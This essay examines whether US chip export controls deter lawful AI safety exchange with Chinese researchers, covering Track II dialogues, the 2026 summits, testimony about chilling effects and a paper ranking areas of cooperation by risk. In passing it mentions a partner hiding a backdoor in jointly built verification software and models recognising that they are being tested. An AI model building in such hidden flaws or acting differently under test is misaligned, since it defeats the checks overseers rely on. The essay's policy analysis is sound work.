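# Does US export-control politics deter AI safety cooperation with Chinese researchers?

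## Unofficial AI safety exchange between the United States and China

For about seven years, researchers in the United States and China have discussed AI risks with each other outside official channels. They meet at private conferences, sign joint statements, compare ways of testing AI models and sometimes write papers together. The two countries build nearly all of the most capable models, and each treats the other's AI industry as a strategic rival. Partly for that reason, the US government restricts the sale of advanced computer chips to China. Some Americans who take part in the exchange, or would like to, say this policy makes them hold back even from legal contact, because officials might treat it as a violation and punish them. People disagree about how much useful work this fear prevents, and about whether stopping the exchange would be a loss.

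AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm, through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend, and how to prevent it. Much of this research consists of testing models before release. Researchers may ask a model to break into a practice computer network, or to help with the steps of making a pathogen, and measure how far it gets. Other researchers record a model's internal numerical activity while it works on a task and try to interpret it, for instance to find signs that the model has recognised that it is being tested. Verification researchers work on the records, sensors and inspection procedures needed to check compliance with agreements. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of the models that either may train, each would want to check the other's compliance without exposing its own data centres to spying.

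Some of this work needs no foreign partner. An American can study the internals of a Chinese model because several Chinese developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. But common testing standards require some agreement on method, and verification has little value unless experts on both sides trust the same procedure. Verification also involves chips and data centres most directly, and these are the main focus of American export controls.

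### Kinds of contact

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments. In Track II talks, the participants are experts, often former officials, who do not represent their governments. Track 1.5 talks also include some serving officials. The argument for unofficial talks is that they are deniable, so officials can take up an idea that comes out of them or walk away. In *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has worked in government, described Track II as a place to explore where the two countries' policies might overlap. Edelman added that officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, had met considerable scepticism about such talks inside and outside government. Edelman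 did not claim that they give anyone better access than official talks.

Joint papers are a technical form of exchange rather than a diplomatic one, and their authors' names and employers stay on the public record. This makes papers the easiest form of exchange to count and the easiest for a congressional investigator to find.

Conferences bring together people who might never accept an invitation to a private dialogue. Edelman and his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, shared a stage at a United Nations conference on AI and security in Geneva in the summer of 2026. In July, Shanghai held the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, where President Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of his keynote speech to safety.

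Contact between companies is the least documented. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists staff of the American developer Anthropic and of Google DeepMind alongside Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, but this falls short of direct contact between engineers at different companies. Yet Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that companies hold much of the newest knowledge about AI risk, while governments have the authority to act on it. Company engineers are also the people most likely to have information protected by export law, which retired diplomats at Track II meetings seldom have.

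### The main unofficial forums

The best-known meetings of scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. They were started in October 2023 by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Andrew Yao, also a Turing laureate, and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum runs the series, which has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and, in 2026, London. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the London meeting. Over three days, the participants drafted and signed a statement urging states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and to commit to preventing them. They warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would be able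 to mount some attacks that only states can mount now. Their priorities included stronger safeguards on the most advanced models and better capacity to evaluate them.

In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the Venice meeting to a Cold War precedent, the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called scientists from East and West together over nuclear weapons. But Edelman observed that AI, unlike the bomb, came from private companies with help from universities, and that no state has a monopoly on it. A group of eminent professors therefore has less of the relevant knowledge than a group of nuclear physicists did in the 1950s.

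On the Chinese side, the same person can hold both unofficial and national roles. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, reports that Yao, who helped found IDAIS, is also one of the leaders of CnAISDA, China's AI safety institute. Such people can take ideas to those with influence, which is much of the purpose of Track II. Americans who distrust the exchange can cite the same overlap as a reason for caution.

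Brookings and Tsinghua have led an older, narrower Track II dialogue on AI in national security since about 2019. Edelman described it as a matter "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Its concerns include terrorists or criminals who might use AI for biological or cyber attacks, and unintended conflict between the two countries. Hass said that some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then the talks advance suddenly.

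Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, does much of its work helping the two communities understand each other. It has hosted safety forums at the Shanghai conference and publishes an English newsletter on AI safety in China. One issue, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, collected the opinions of Chinese scholars in May 2026. Xiao thought a sweeping framework for cooperation was unrealistic and proposed narrow projects instead, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint exercises simulating AI accidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted the two sides to share safety incident reports and methods for evaluating models. But Cai insisted on reciprocity and said China would not let the United States subject it to review procedures that Washington alone had defined.

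### The official talks

Unofficial dialogues have had to carry more of the conversation because the governments have talked so little. The official record is short:

- **May 2024, Geneva.** Six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed to bring their experts together, delegations held the first official meeting on AI. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure", as Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, reported. Hass later called the meeting "shambolic".
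- **Late 2024 to spring 2026.** Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached before the new round of talks. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, and two years passed without another official dialogue on AI.
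- **May 2026, Beijing.** President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no details of its scope.
- **September 2026, Washington.** Trade negotiators held a first discussion of AI within their regular consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At the summit that followed, the governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", in the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and agreed on a channel for incidents. The White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs,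 though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.
- **November 2026, Shenzhen.** Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI.

The Shenzhen result is hard to assess. Bessent counted an agreement to involve humans in military AI decisions among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for lasting human control of AI, but mentions no agreement on military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither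 side had explained how the arrangement would work. Bessent had also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the item closest to safety researchers' work, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention it. The two presidents will have another chance soon if they meet again in Miami in December, as Ng expects in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

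This is ambiguous encouragement for an American researcher invited to Beijing. Treasury Secretary Bessent now publicly discusses model testing and incident reporting, which have long been subjects of unofficial talks. But his department keeps the SDN List, the register of sanctioned people and organisations with whom Americans may do almost no business, and Xiao recounts that during the summer Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the September dialogue but warned in the same message against any drift "toward global governance". None of the reported outcomes of the year's three summits gives private researchers an assurance about their own contacts.

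### Export controls and their purpose

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or people, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may send items covered by the EAR to without a licence. Several Chinese universities and technology companies are on the list.

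The current argument concerns export controls that began in October 2022, when BIS started requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips, computers that contain them and the machines that make advanced chips. It also restricted the help that Americans may give to advanced chip factories in China. A year later, after the American chip designer Nvidia had produced slower versions for Chinese customers, BIS tightened the limits. The United States has since both loosened and tightened its policy. By November 2026 Chinese buyers could obtain Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, and Bessent said they could not get anything more advanced. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese customers' use of advanced chips in data centres outside China, where they had been able to rent computing power.

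BIS justified the 2022 rules on military grounds, saying that advanced chips help to design weapons, run surveillance and train military AI systems. Keeping an American lead in AI has become a second purpose. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computer systems. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks the controls are self-defeating, because Beijing does not want to depend on American chips and the restrictions only speed up its efforts to make its own. Bessent said that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s, which fits this argument, although he took the low orders to show that China was still many years behind.

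MacCarthy concedes that politics is moving in the opposite direction. Congress was considering bills that would give it power over exports of advanced chips, make companies track the chips they sell and press allies to withhold more chipmaking equipment. As MacCarthy describes them, these measures all concern hardware, and none would regulate conversations about AI safety.

Researchers who don't work with chips may still have reason to think about the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations cover some non-public technical knowledge as well as goods, so explaining something to a foreign colleague can count as an export, though research meant for open publication is generally exempt. The Huang scandal was unrelated to that distinction, but it showed how quickly a personal tie to a Chinese national can become a political matter. People who worry about contact with China tend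 to have that political risk in mind as well as the regulations.

### Being forbidden and being afraid

Suppose an American scientist has built a set of questions to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, and a colleague at a Chinese university asks for a copy. The scientist does not send it. Perhaps the law requires a licence for that material, in which case the controls have worked as intended. Perhaps the law allows the scientist to send it, but lawyers at the scientist's university over-comply, refusing permission to stay well clear of the rules. The scientist may also judge that the questions would be dangerous in the wrong hands, or have no time to reply.

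A chilling effect, by contrast, occurs when people avoid lawful activity because they fear being punished for it. A scientist may fear punishment outside the courts, such as a subpoena from a congressional committee, the loss of a federal grant or trouble at the border. This fear can change behaviour even when the danger is small. It can also influence an institution's lawyers, so over-compliance may begin with fear among the people who run the institution.

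From outside, these cases all look the same, because the Chinese colleague receives nothing. A drop in joint papers or a researcher's absence from a conference therefore cannot by itself establish a chilling effect. That would also require evidence that the exchange was lawful, that the American would otherwise have gone ahead, and that fear of punishment prevented it. Testimony helps with the last point but is often unclear about who is afraid of whom. Xiao writes that chances for Chinese and American researchers to meet directly have become "increasingly limited", and asks for venues where taking part carries no political, regulatory or reputational penalty. Xiao does not say which government would impose the penalty, and a Chinese scientist may be as worried about Beijing as about Washington.

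Those who follow the exchange disagree about what holds it back. Some believe that fear of Washington stops lawful safety work that would benefit both countries. Others think caution towards Chinese partners is warranted, because results that make AI safer can also make a rival's systems more capable, and because the Chinese state may obtain whatever its researchers learn. Still others think the larger obstacles are mainly distrust between the two governments and limits on what Beijing and the companies are willing to share, so exchange would remain limited even if Americans had nothing to fear.

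## The view that fear of Washington stops lawful safety work

The most direct account of this fear comes from Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who spent two weeks in China in July 2026. He had talked with people at American AI safety organisations about their work in China and the work they wanted to do there but did not feel confident doing. In *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a September episode of The Cognitive Revolution, he said they repeatedly worried that, because of the export controls, "anything we do could be painted as a violation". They often expected any punishment to come from their own government, not from Beijing.

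According to Labenz, these organisations want to compare ideas about safety and start joint projects with Chinese researchers, but many are afraid to in case officials make an example of them, probably over something the rules allow. He says they are in no position to leak the leading companies' secrets and do not want to speed up Chinese AI.

Chinese researchers described the same refusals. Some told Labenz that Americans had turned down their proposals for joint projects, saying only that they could not do it. The Chinese researchers did not know why. Labenz added that some of them are now reluctant to collaborate in return.

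Will Knight of WIRED heard something similar while reporting in China that summer. A researcher in cybersecurity and AI told Knight that he could not collaborate with Americans because restrictions meant they were "not allowed to". The researcher had built a benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure how well AI models can hack, and wanted American companies to take part but was not sure how to go about it. This may be a different problem from the one Labenz describes, since the Americans may have believed that the law forbade the work. A lawyer might also have reasonable questions about a hacking benchmark.

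If fear does explain the refusals, it now prevents more potential collaboration than it would have a few years ago, because there is much more Chinese safety research to join. The notes to the second part of The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cite a Concordia AI database in which Chinese safety papers rise from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. Labenz also attended the opening of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, whose organisers want to send students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing. Speakers there presented work by American and British safety groups as their inspiration.

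### University scientists

Academics give similar accounts. Mengye Ren, an assistant professor of computer science at New York University, told The Wire China in spring 2026 that "the chilling effect is real" and that people worry whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. The magazine also quoted an unnamed computer scientist at a leading American public university as saying that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side." His research is all in the public domain, but he is very careful in his dealings with colleagues in China because he fears unwanted scrutiny.

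The unnamed professor's account is stronger evidence than Ren's because he describes his own conduct and gives his reason for it, while Ren describes a general mood. The export rules generally exempt open research, so the professor is probably holding back from contact that the law allows.

Ren went further, saying from personal observation that there were "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. That claim is too strong. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reported in March 2026 that American and Chinese researchers had largely kept writing papers together for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference where Ren had been communications chair the year before.

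The academics also blame policies other than export controls. The Wire China wrote its article after NeurIPS briefly barred institutions under US sanctions, but the scientists it interviewed also pointed to visa restrictions and the legacy of the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that began under the first Trump administration and ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. The fear is also older than the AI chip controls of October 2022. Three years earlier, the physicist Gross, speaking for the American Physical Society, told Physics Today it was disturbing that "the actions of my own government make me afraid of collaborating". Chip controls may have given AI researchers a new reason for an existing fear, in which case lifting the controls would not remove all of it.

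### How a small risk can stop useful work

The argument for this view begins with unclear rules and does not depend on punishment being common. Caroline Wagner and Denis Simon make it in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness In US Research Collaboration*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy. They argue that the government has created disclosure requirements, funding restrictions and penalties but has never told working scientists which joint projects are clearly safe. They say unclassified research is open in name but still subject to unpredictable political scrutiny. Researchers therefore have to guess, and "guessing incorrectly can carry severe consequences", as the two wrote in the journal *Science* in March 2026.

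Wagner and Simon are writing about science in general and are more cautious about AI. Their draft guidelines provisionally put AI in the most restricted category, pending discussion of which parts belong elsewhere. Still, several events of 2026 support their complaint about unpredictability. Fortune (2026) reported that five Democratic senators had objected to the administration's "unpredictable approach" to advanced AI. The senators cited a Commerce Department export-control directive of 12 June that forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide. A small research group that saw this happen to one of the country's largest AI developers could reasonably doubt its own reading of the rules.

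A Chinese partner's legal position can change just as quickly. In July US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of one of Anthropic's. Bessent then warned of possible sanctions, according to Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026), while BIS was investigating whether such companies had obtained advanced American chips illegally. An American group planning a joint safety test with one of them could not know whether the company would be under sanctions by the time the results came out.

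An inquiry can take up months of staff time and run up substantial legal fees even if it finds no violation, and donors may leave before it ends. Individuals also have careers to protect. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, a career guide, warns of growing American scrutiny of people with close ties to China, even in some jobs that require no security clearance. It cites Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who has suggested that close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals could make a clearance harder to get. Many people in AI safety hope to work in government at some point, and such contact could lose them a job without their ever being told why.

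The benefits of safety cooperation go mostly to people other than those who organise it. If a joint workshop leads laboratories in both countries to adopt a better test for dangerous models, everyone becomes slightly safer. 80,000 Hours describes the reduction of catastrophic AI risk as a global public good, meaning that whoever provides it receives only a small part of its value. Such goods tend to be in short supply even when nobody threatens the people who provide them.

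### The part played by lawyers

Labenz thinks some of the organisations have had "somewhat bad legal advice". They asked their lawyers what they could do, and the lawyers gave them a short list of things that were definitely allowed and a long list of things that might cause trouble. The organisations then avoided everything on the long list.

This can happen even if the lawyers make no mistakes. Clients blame a lawyer whose advice gets them into trouble, but they don't complain about a workshop that never took place. A lawyer asked about the risks of a joint project will therefore list all of them, and may be unable to say how likely each one is. The organisation's directors have to decide whether the project is worth the risk. If they treat the list as a set of prohibitions, nobody weighs the risk against the benefit. Small nonprofits are probably more prone to this than universities, which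 often employ export-law specialists who have seen many such cases.

The lawyers' caution has some basis too. According to an article in Lawfare, American companies risk breaking export law even when they test in good faith, and entirely inside the United States, whether their own models could help with biological weapons. The risk arises because many of the leading biosecurity experts they need for these tests are foreign nationals. If domestic safety testing can raise this problem, a lawyer has reason to hesitate over a joint test with a laboratory in Shanghai.

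### An illustrative calculation

In this example, whose figures are invented, a small American nonprofit is deciding whether to hold a workshop with a Chinese university on methods for testing AI models. The workshop would be worth $1 million to the world through better tests, but the nonprofit would gain only $20,000 of that, in reputation and easier fundraising. There is a 1% chance that the workshop sets off a congressional or Commerce Department inquiry, which would cost the nonprofit $3 million and close it.

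The expected cost of the inquiry is 1% of $3 million, or $30,000. This is more than the $20,000 the nonprofit would gain, so it will cancel if it considers only its own interests. The world then loses a workshop with an expected net value of $970,000. The nonprofit would go ahead only if it put the chance of an inquiry below about 0.67%, but the workshop would be worth holding for the world as a whole at any chance below 33%. If the chance is between those two figures, fear of an inquiry would stop a worthwhile workshop.

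The result depends heavily on the chance of an inquiry, which nobody can measure. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected cost falls to $3,000 and the workshop goes ahead. A lawyer who says only that "there is some risk" has not told the directors whether the chance is low enough to hold the workshop.

The chance of an inquiry may also depend on how many other groups take part. Suppose each American group holds one workshop a year, and there is a 10% chance each year that investigators pick one group to make an example of, however many are active.

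| Groups taking part | Chance that investigators pick a given group | Expected cost to that group | Group's expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | $3,000 | $17,000 gain |
| 20 | 0.5% | $15,000 | $5,000 gain |
| 10 | 1% | $30,000 | $10,000 loss |
| 5 | 2% | $60,000 | $40,000 loss |

If 20 groups are active, each has reason to continue, but if ten drop out for unrelated reasons, the other ten all have reason to stop, even though the government has done nothing new. The field is small enough for this to matter. 80,000 Hours estimated that, as of 2021, around 100 people worldwide were working full-time on coordination between China and the West on AI safety.

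An obvious objection to this calculation is that a safety nonprofit exists to benefit the public, so it should count the whole $1 million and not just its own $20,000. It should then also count the other work it could no longer do if an inquiry closed it. If that work were worth $20 million to the world, the expected cost of the inquiry would rise to $230,000, still far below $1 million, so a nonprofit that reasoned this way would hold the workshop. To justify refusing, its directors would have to believe that an inquiry was much more likely, or that it would also damage other safety groups. The second belief is plausible, since 80,000 Hours warns people in this area against acting alone where one person's mistake could set back the whole field. But directors may also refuse simply because they are responsible for their organisation's survival, and on these figures that would be a poor decision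 for the public.

The $1 million figure is open to dispute. Anyone who thinks a workshop on testing would mainly help China build more capable models would use a smaller number, perhaps a negative one, and would be glad to see the workshop cancelled.

### How reliable the testimony is

Labenz recorded the series under Chatham House rules, which allow people to repeat what they heard but not to identify who said it, so nobody else can tell how many organisations spoke of this fear or what kind of work they do. The passage is Labenz's paraphrase and takes up a few minutes of an episode of more than three hours. It gives no example of an organisation that, out of fear, dropped a specific project it knew to be lawful.

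Labenz is sceptical of the chip controls, and harm to safety research is a useful argument against them, especially with listeners who care about AI safety. But he paid for the trip himself, and he told his listeners that the podcast is sponsored by Anthropic, which has argued publicly for denying advanced chips to China. If the sponsorship influenced him, it would have led him to play the problem down. He also blames the organisations and their lawyers for part of the trouble, which makes his account more credible, since a simple attack on the controls would have put all the blame on the government.

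No American safety organisation appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the fear in its own name. This silence is hard to interpret, because a group that fears attention has good reason to keep quiet and other groups have little reason to raise the subject.

Some named Americans, however, meet Chinese counterparts openly. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* that they went to China two weeks before the May summit, as private researchers and policy specialists, to discuss the risk of people losing control of AI. Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spoke at the Beijing conference that Knight attended. China-US Focus reported that Max Tegmark and David Krueger, two American researchers known for their warnings about AI, joined Chinese experts in a discussion hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI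 Safety Dialogue?*, written by someone who has taken part in Track II talks, found that exchanges among think tanks, experts and companies stayed "relatively active" while the official dialogue was stalled.

Companies have received Chinese visitors too. In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow its AI development if the United States did.

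Americans in the field do not seem to fear all contact with Chinese colleagues, but the contacts described above were speeches, panels and policy discussions. At OpenAI the visitors gave the briefing, and an American who listens to a talk about Chinese policy exports very little information. Labenz's sources were worried about research collaborations, in which Americans might have to send test questions, code or unpublished results to China. A researcher could easily be willing to speak in Beijing but unwilling to share such material.

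*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a blog post by someone who works on the controls, argues that the United States can restrict chips and still talk to China about safety, because different institutions do the two jobs. It says that engagement led by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Concordia is only "slightly hindered". It concedes that controls that stop China from developing its most advanced models hamper engagement unnecessarily. But the harm it discusses is Chinese resentment, and it does not consider whether Americans are afraid. Neither the post nor Labenz gives much evidence of how much safety work has gone ahead or stopped.

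Labenz's account is credible evidence that some American organisations have this fear and turn down joint research because of it. Knight's report and the unnamed professor's remarks are consistent with his account, although neither concerns an American safety organisation. Labenz's account is much weaker evidence that the fear is "pervasive", as he calls it, because he gives no numbers and someone who heard the same complaint from a few people in a small field might use the same word.

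### Whether the organisations should be bolder

Labenz advised the organisations to "be a little braver, be a little bolder" and see what happens. He guessed that they might well be fine. He thought the Trump administration's hostility to AI safety was already fading, and that if officials did go after a safety group, the fight might be worth having. He admitted that this was "cheap talk", since nobody, including him, wants to fight the federal government. He also wanted officials to make clear that the chip rules are not meant to interfere with safety research.

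If Labenz is right that the danger is small, the organisations are, as he says, doing much of this damage to themselves. It would still be a chilling effect, but the organisations could partly remedy it by asking their lawyers how likely each risk is and what would reduce it.

Wagner and Simon instead want scientific societies to act first, by agreeing on standards that everyone can follow. They consider it unfair to ask individual scholars, or even a single university's oversight office, to risk the attention that contact with China can bring. The invented figures above support their approach, because a group could expect to lose by taking Labenz's advice alone but to gain by taking it together with 19 others.

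## The view that caution towards Chinese partners is warranted

An American group that turns down a joint project out of fear may still be right to do so if the project would have done more harm than good. People who favour caution think even some lawful exchanges would do more harm than good. They point out that much of what makes an AI system safer also makes it more useful, and they expect Chinese companies and the Chinese military to use whatever they learn.

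Not everyone who urges caution opposes contact. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation that does much of its work for the government, recommends meeting Chinese safety experts now, so that the two sides know each other if they need to cooperate later. But it suggests that avoiding technical matters may be safer.

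### Four risks of working with a rival

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the most careful list of the dangers, identifying four, although it was written by people who want more cooperation. Its 22 authors include Bengio, who co-founded IDAIS; two staff members of the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS; and two RAND researchers.

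Safety research may make AI more powerful everywhere. If a joint project finds a way to make models follow instructions more reliably, developers can put them to more uses, including harmful ones. A country that would rather keep the improvement to itself loses by sharing it. The authors add that the added capability could be a reason not to do some projects at all, even alone.

Cooperation may also help the rival in particular. The leading country has the most to lose, because its partner may gain knowledge or computing power.

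Some projects would expose secrets about things other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to a country's computer networks, researchers need detailed knowledge of those networks, which few governments would share with a rival. A malicious partner could also hide a backdoor in jointly built software or misuse shared computers.

Bucknall and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of this is. They wrote the list because existing government guidance for researchers covers checking who their partners are and whether the subject is sensitive, but contains little about particular technologies.

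### Why verification and shared protocols come out best

They then judged four areas of safety research against these risks. In outline, their assessments were:

| Area | Makes AI more powerful generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, with exceptions | Avoidable in many cases | Possible, through inspections or chip designs | Hidden flaws that allow cheating |
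| Protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | No direct ones, but a party can slant the rules |
| Infrastructure | Possible | Unlikely to go unnoticed | Depends on what it builds on | Misuse and tampering |
| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Possible, through testing techniques | Depends on the subject | Depends on the access that testers get |

Protocols are agreed written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for what developers should check before they release a model. Writing them mostly involves organising what both sides already know, so there is little to leak. This can work even for sensitive subjects like protecting model weights. Each company must keep its own defences secret, but countries have long agreed on common cryptography standards while keeping their own systems secret. The main danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues describe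 how Chinese organisations promoted telecommunications standards that suited them and then enforced these on foreign companies in China, but consider such misuse an exception.

In a January 2025 commentary, RAND also favoured this kind of work and suggested that the United States might gain from it. At the time, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, which American officials were still discussing.

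Verification is another relatively safe area for cooperation because it rarely teaches anyone how to build a better model. An inspector only has to confirm or refute a claim the other side has already made, such as that a developer used no more than a certain amount of computing power. Negotiators can also limit what inspectors see. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory to observe it, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

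Serious risks remain. An inspector in a data centre might learn how its security works, and a partner who helps to design a checking tool might build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws. That could help against hidden flaws in software, but it would do little to prevent an inspector from learning about a data centre's security.

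Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, are harder to share. To find the worst a model can do, testers use techniques that draw out its full ability, and these can also improve its ordinary performance. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" produced much better answers on many tasks, and developers have since written that instruction into some of their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. Testing whether models produce false or biased content is less risky, as is studying whether the test questions were in a model's training data.

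Shared infrastructure, meaning software and computing power, is difficult to confine to safety work, since a cluster of chips that can run a large safety experiment can also train a weapon system. Testing software is an exception. The British government's AI safety institute has published Inspect, a general framework for running tests, and sharing such a tool probably reveals nothing sensitive.

The paper does not tell researchers to avoid all joint work on evaluations and infrastructure, but its ranking gives some support to American organisations that refuse to cooperate on testing. The Chinese researcher who told WIRED's Knight that he wanted American companies to take part in his hacking benchmark was proposing work in one of the riskier areas. An American might have had good reasons to decline, even without fearing the US government. Refusing a workshop on how to report AI incidents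 would be much harder to justify.

Verification is also the area closest to the chips that export controls restrict, so an organisation that followed the ranking could make its lawyers more worried.

### Human feedback and capability spillover

Many AI safety results are useful for other purposes. Some make AI systems more powerful or more widely usable, an effect called capability spillover. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its usual form, people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers concerned with safety helped to develop the technique as a way to make AI do what people want. It also made models far more useful, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

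RAND points out that the technique works for any set of values. A developer can use it to train a model to support freedom and equality, or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. Other safety work needs some adaptation before it helps a rival. For example, a test of whether a model can break into computers could become a training exercise in doing so.

Spillover can also be unplanned and happen years later. Researchers who study the inner workings of models mainly want evidence that a system is safe to use. In a few cases, according to RAND, their discoveries have inspired new designs that need less computing power. These designs do not make models safer, but they help developers who are short of chips, including those in China under American export controls. A safety result could therefore weaken the controls without anyone breaking them.

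But RAND gives only a few cases of this, and they do not show that the knowledge reached China through joint research. American researchers published the main papers on human feedback, and anyone could read them.

### Better brakes and faster driving

RAND also compares safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes", which could help Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously". This argument would hold even if safety research never made a model more capable. An army that does not trust an AI system will keep it away from important decisions. If American research made the system more dependable, the army might start using it in weapons or command centres. China would then be a stronger military competitor, and a system that was safer but still unreliable could set off a crisis.

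Whether an American safety method reduces accidents in the Chinese military depends on how many more AI systems the military uses as a result. Suppose, with invented figures, that it uses ten systems, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in any year. On average there would be one accident every five years. The safety method then halves the chance to 1%. If the military responds by using 15 systems, accidents fall to about one every seven years. If it uses 30, they rise to about one every three years. At 20 systems, the extra use exactly cancels the benefit.

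RAND does not estimate how strongly Chinese users would respond, and the response probably differs between armies and companies. Commanders have a strong reason to wait for a reliable system, because a failure could kill their own soldiers. Commercial developers seem to wait less. CTV News reported in July 2026 that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and concentrate on making their models more capable. If these laboratories will release their models anyway, better safety methods would mostly reduce the harm those models cause.

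The usual argument for sharing is that an unsafe Chinese system endangers everyone. RAND accepts that an accident in China could spread beyond its borders, and gives this as a reason to talk to Chinese experts, but it disputes whether technical help would make such accidents less likely. The case for helping is fairly strong for models that Chinese companies already publish for anyone to download, but RAND's caution is more convincing for military systems that China has not yet dared to use.

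### The precedent of nuclear locks

Both sides of this argument cite the history of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons themselves.

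The United States did not share the locks with Pakistan. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch readiness if it had firmer control over them, which would raise the overall risk.

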